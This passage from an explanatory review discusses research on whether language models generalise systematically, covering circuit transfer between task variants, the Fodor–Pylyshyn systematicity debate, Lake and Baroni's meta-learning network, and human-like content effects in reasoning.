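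The study tested three open models, with up to eight billion parameters, on four tasks. In the name task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave an apple to someone, and it must name Mary as the recipient. In the box task, it reads which object is in which box and must say what one box contains. The other two tasks were adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. The table shows how many pairs of versions had circuits that worked both ways, only one way, or neither way.

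| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The clearest evidence that a model uses separate mechanisms for two versions of a task comes from the seven pairs in which neither circuit worked for the other version. All seven were in the name and box tasks, but addition contributed only five pairs, all from one model. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. In the box task, the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

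Even in the seven clearest pairs, the two circuits overlapped considerably, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways (1 means identical circuits). Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit from a mixture of two unrelated tasks could work about as well on each task as a circuit made for that task alone. A circuit that works on two versions may therefore combine separate mechanisms, so the 43 pairs don't prove that the versions shared a mechanism.

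These results don't show failed transfer, because Rai and colleagues used only tasks that each model could do reasonably well, and a model can answer two versions of a task correctly through different circuits. If separate circuits cause failures, accuracy should drop most between versions whose circuits don't work for each other, but the study did not test this.

### The dispute over recombining parts

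An older argument holds that neural networks are inherently prone to failures of this kind. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand one sentence also understand related ones. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", for example, also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this property systematicity. A system that builds thoughts from symbols has it automatically, because it represents the first sentence by putting three names into the slots of "introduced", and it can put the same names into different slots. A neural network need not represent the names or the relation as separate parts, so learning the first sentence doesn't guarantee that it can handle the second.

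Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why every human mind behaves systematically, unless the network was just a way of building a symbol system. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered the challenge in *Nature* in 2023 with a training method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They made up many tiny languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times", "fep blicket" means three blue discs. In each training item, a small transformer saw a few translated phrases from one language and had to translate a new one. One colour word appeared only by itself, so the network had to combine it with operations it had seen applied only to other colours. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly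 systematic and concluded that they had met the challenge. GPT-4 scored 58% on the same task.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that good behaviour doesn't answer a question about explanation. They also tested Lake and Baroni's best network and found that its behaviour was not systematic. They kept the examples from the original test and generated 100 new phrases to translate. The network translated 51 of the phrases correctly whatever words and colours the phrases used, 24 only sometimes and 25 never.

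One of the phrases was a slight variation on a phrase from the original test. In English, it reads "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red. "Blue thrice" gives three blue discs, and "after" puts these first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave that answer for 46% of the possible assignments of words to colours. Grouping the words differently gives another defensible answer, and counting both brings the total to 70%. The choice of colour should be irrelevant, but accuracy was 16% when the word that had appeared only by itself meant yellow and 62% when it meant green.

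The network also depended on the lengths in its training data, where every operation produced between two and eight discs. It could not learn to repeat a disc either once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any operations of length four, those networks could not reliably repeat a disc four times, although their training had included lengths three and five.

These failures undermine the claim that this training method produces systematic behaviour. They are weaker evidence about large language models, since the network was small, had a tiny fixed vocabulary and learned only this game. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases. They expect people to have no trouble with the missing length of four, which is plausible, but people might well make mistakes on the longer phrases.

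Other small networks with standard designs have learned to transfer a structure, though only under some conditions. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer two groups of invented items with identical relations inside each group. The training data named the counterparts of some items in the other group, and the transformer had to work out the rest. It first memorised its training facts, then learned to chain two facts together, and only later learned to find the counterparts.

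Chaining facts improved steadily as the models grew, but finding counterparts did not. The ability to find counterparts almost never emerged in the narrowest models, was most likely to emerge in those of middling width, and became harder to learn again in the widest. It also failed to emerge when the data had too few different relations or when training pushed the model's weights too strongly towards zero. These results are consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that nothing in a network guarantees systematic behaviour, but they also show that a network can acquire some of it from data. Some of the transformers had only one layer, so the sizes at which the ability appeared and disappeared don't carry over to commercial models.

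### Errors that people share

The systematicity argument assumes that human thought is systematic, but in experiments people often reason better about some content than about other content with the same logic. The classic example is the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, in which people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if this, then that". When the rule uses arbitrary letters or symbols, many people turn over the cards it mentions. They do much better when the rule is realistic, such as one about who may drink beer. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same advantage for realistic rules in language models.

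Studdiford and Lupyan asked whether the resemblance extends to everyday reasoning and the mechanisms behind it. They gave 142 people short puzzles with two possible endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver must say where the painting is now. It is still north of him. On this type of puzzle, people were right 58% of the time for nearby things such as paintings and 64% for distant ones such as cities. They averaged 71% across all the puzzles.

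Changing a single word could make a much larger difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of answers correctly had the coffee getting colder. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1% had it getting colder. The stew result may reflect how people read rather than how they reason about causes. Readers of a story that mentions stew and then a stove may connect the two, much as someone solving a maths problem that mentions inflation may try to use it. That doesn't explain why the coffee result was different, unless readers more easily picture stew on a stove, in which case the content of the story does affect their answers.

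Google's small Gemma-4-12b did poorly on the same kinds of puzzle as people, with a correlation of 0.89 between their results across the puzzle types. Many of the errors on single puzzles recurred across the 46 models. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again. Common wording doesn't explain them either, because the models' answers still predicted people's after the researchers controlled for how frequent the word sequences were.

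Studdiford and Lupyan then sorted the attention heads of Gemma-4-12b. Some heads responded to structure, affecting the answer mainly when a relevant word changed, such as "north" to "south". Others responded more to content, such as a change from "painting" to "mountain" that shouldn't affect the answer. Switching off the content heads reduced the model's resemblance to people more than switching off random heads, while switching off the structure heads reduced it less. The pattern held across the 15 models they analysed in this way.

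Switching off the content heads also lowered the models' accuracy, so part of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. More importantly, the resemblance fades as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and their errors were less like human ones. People and middling models may both rely on content, but this can't be assumed of the strongest models, whose internal states the researchers could not examine.

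### Which explanations can be true together

The accounts based on frequency, unused relations and separate circuits can all be true, since the first concerns what training teaches and the other two concern what happens inside the trained model. Training on common formats could produce connections specific to those formats, along with a more general representation that has less influence on the answer. The results of Opiełka and colleagues are consistent with this, though nobody has traced a single task from its frequency in the training text to the circuits that handle it. People's reliance on content is also consistent with it, since they too get most of their practice on familiar material.

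The systematicity argument is compatible with the other accounts only as a claim about explanation. If it means that networks will always fail on new combinations, it conflicts with the frequency account, which predicts that more examples or larger models will fix the failures. The evidence so far favours the frequency account on that point. A few hundred examples greatly improved the small models' handling of zero, and large models now do well on many variant tests that earlier models failed.

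It is harder to tell whether a model that fails on a target has learned the rule only in the form it saw, or has learned it in general and isn't applying it. Existing experiments either control what models learn, by setting training frequency, or move internal states, but none does both.

One experiment could do both. Researchers would invent a relation that no existing text contains and add it to a model's training text at several frequencies, only as open questions. They would then test the model on the relation in multiple-choice form. The table shows which explanation each outcome would favour.

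| Result on the multiple-choice questions | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with the number of open questions in training | The model learned one general rule that serves both formats |
| Accuracy stays low, but copying in the internal state from an open question repairs it | The model represents the relation but does not apply it |
| Accuracy stays low until training includes multiple-choice examples | The model learned the rule separately for each format |

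Copying in the state from an unrelated relation would provide the control that Lee and colleagues lacked. Adding a second invented relation and testing the two in a combination absent from the training text would address Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. People should also learn the relation from open questions and then take the multiple-choice test. If they also have trouble when the format changes, the failure needs no explanation specific to neural networks.
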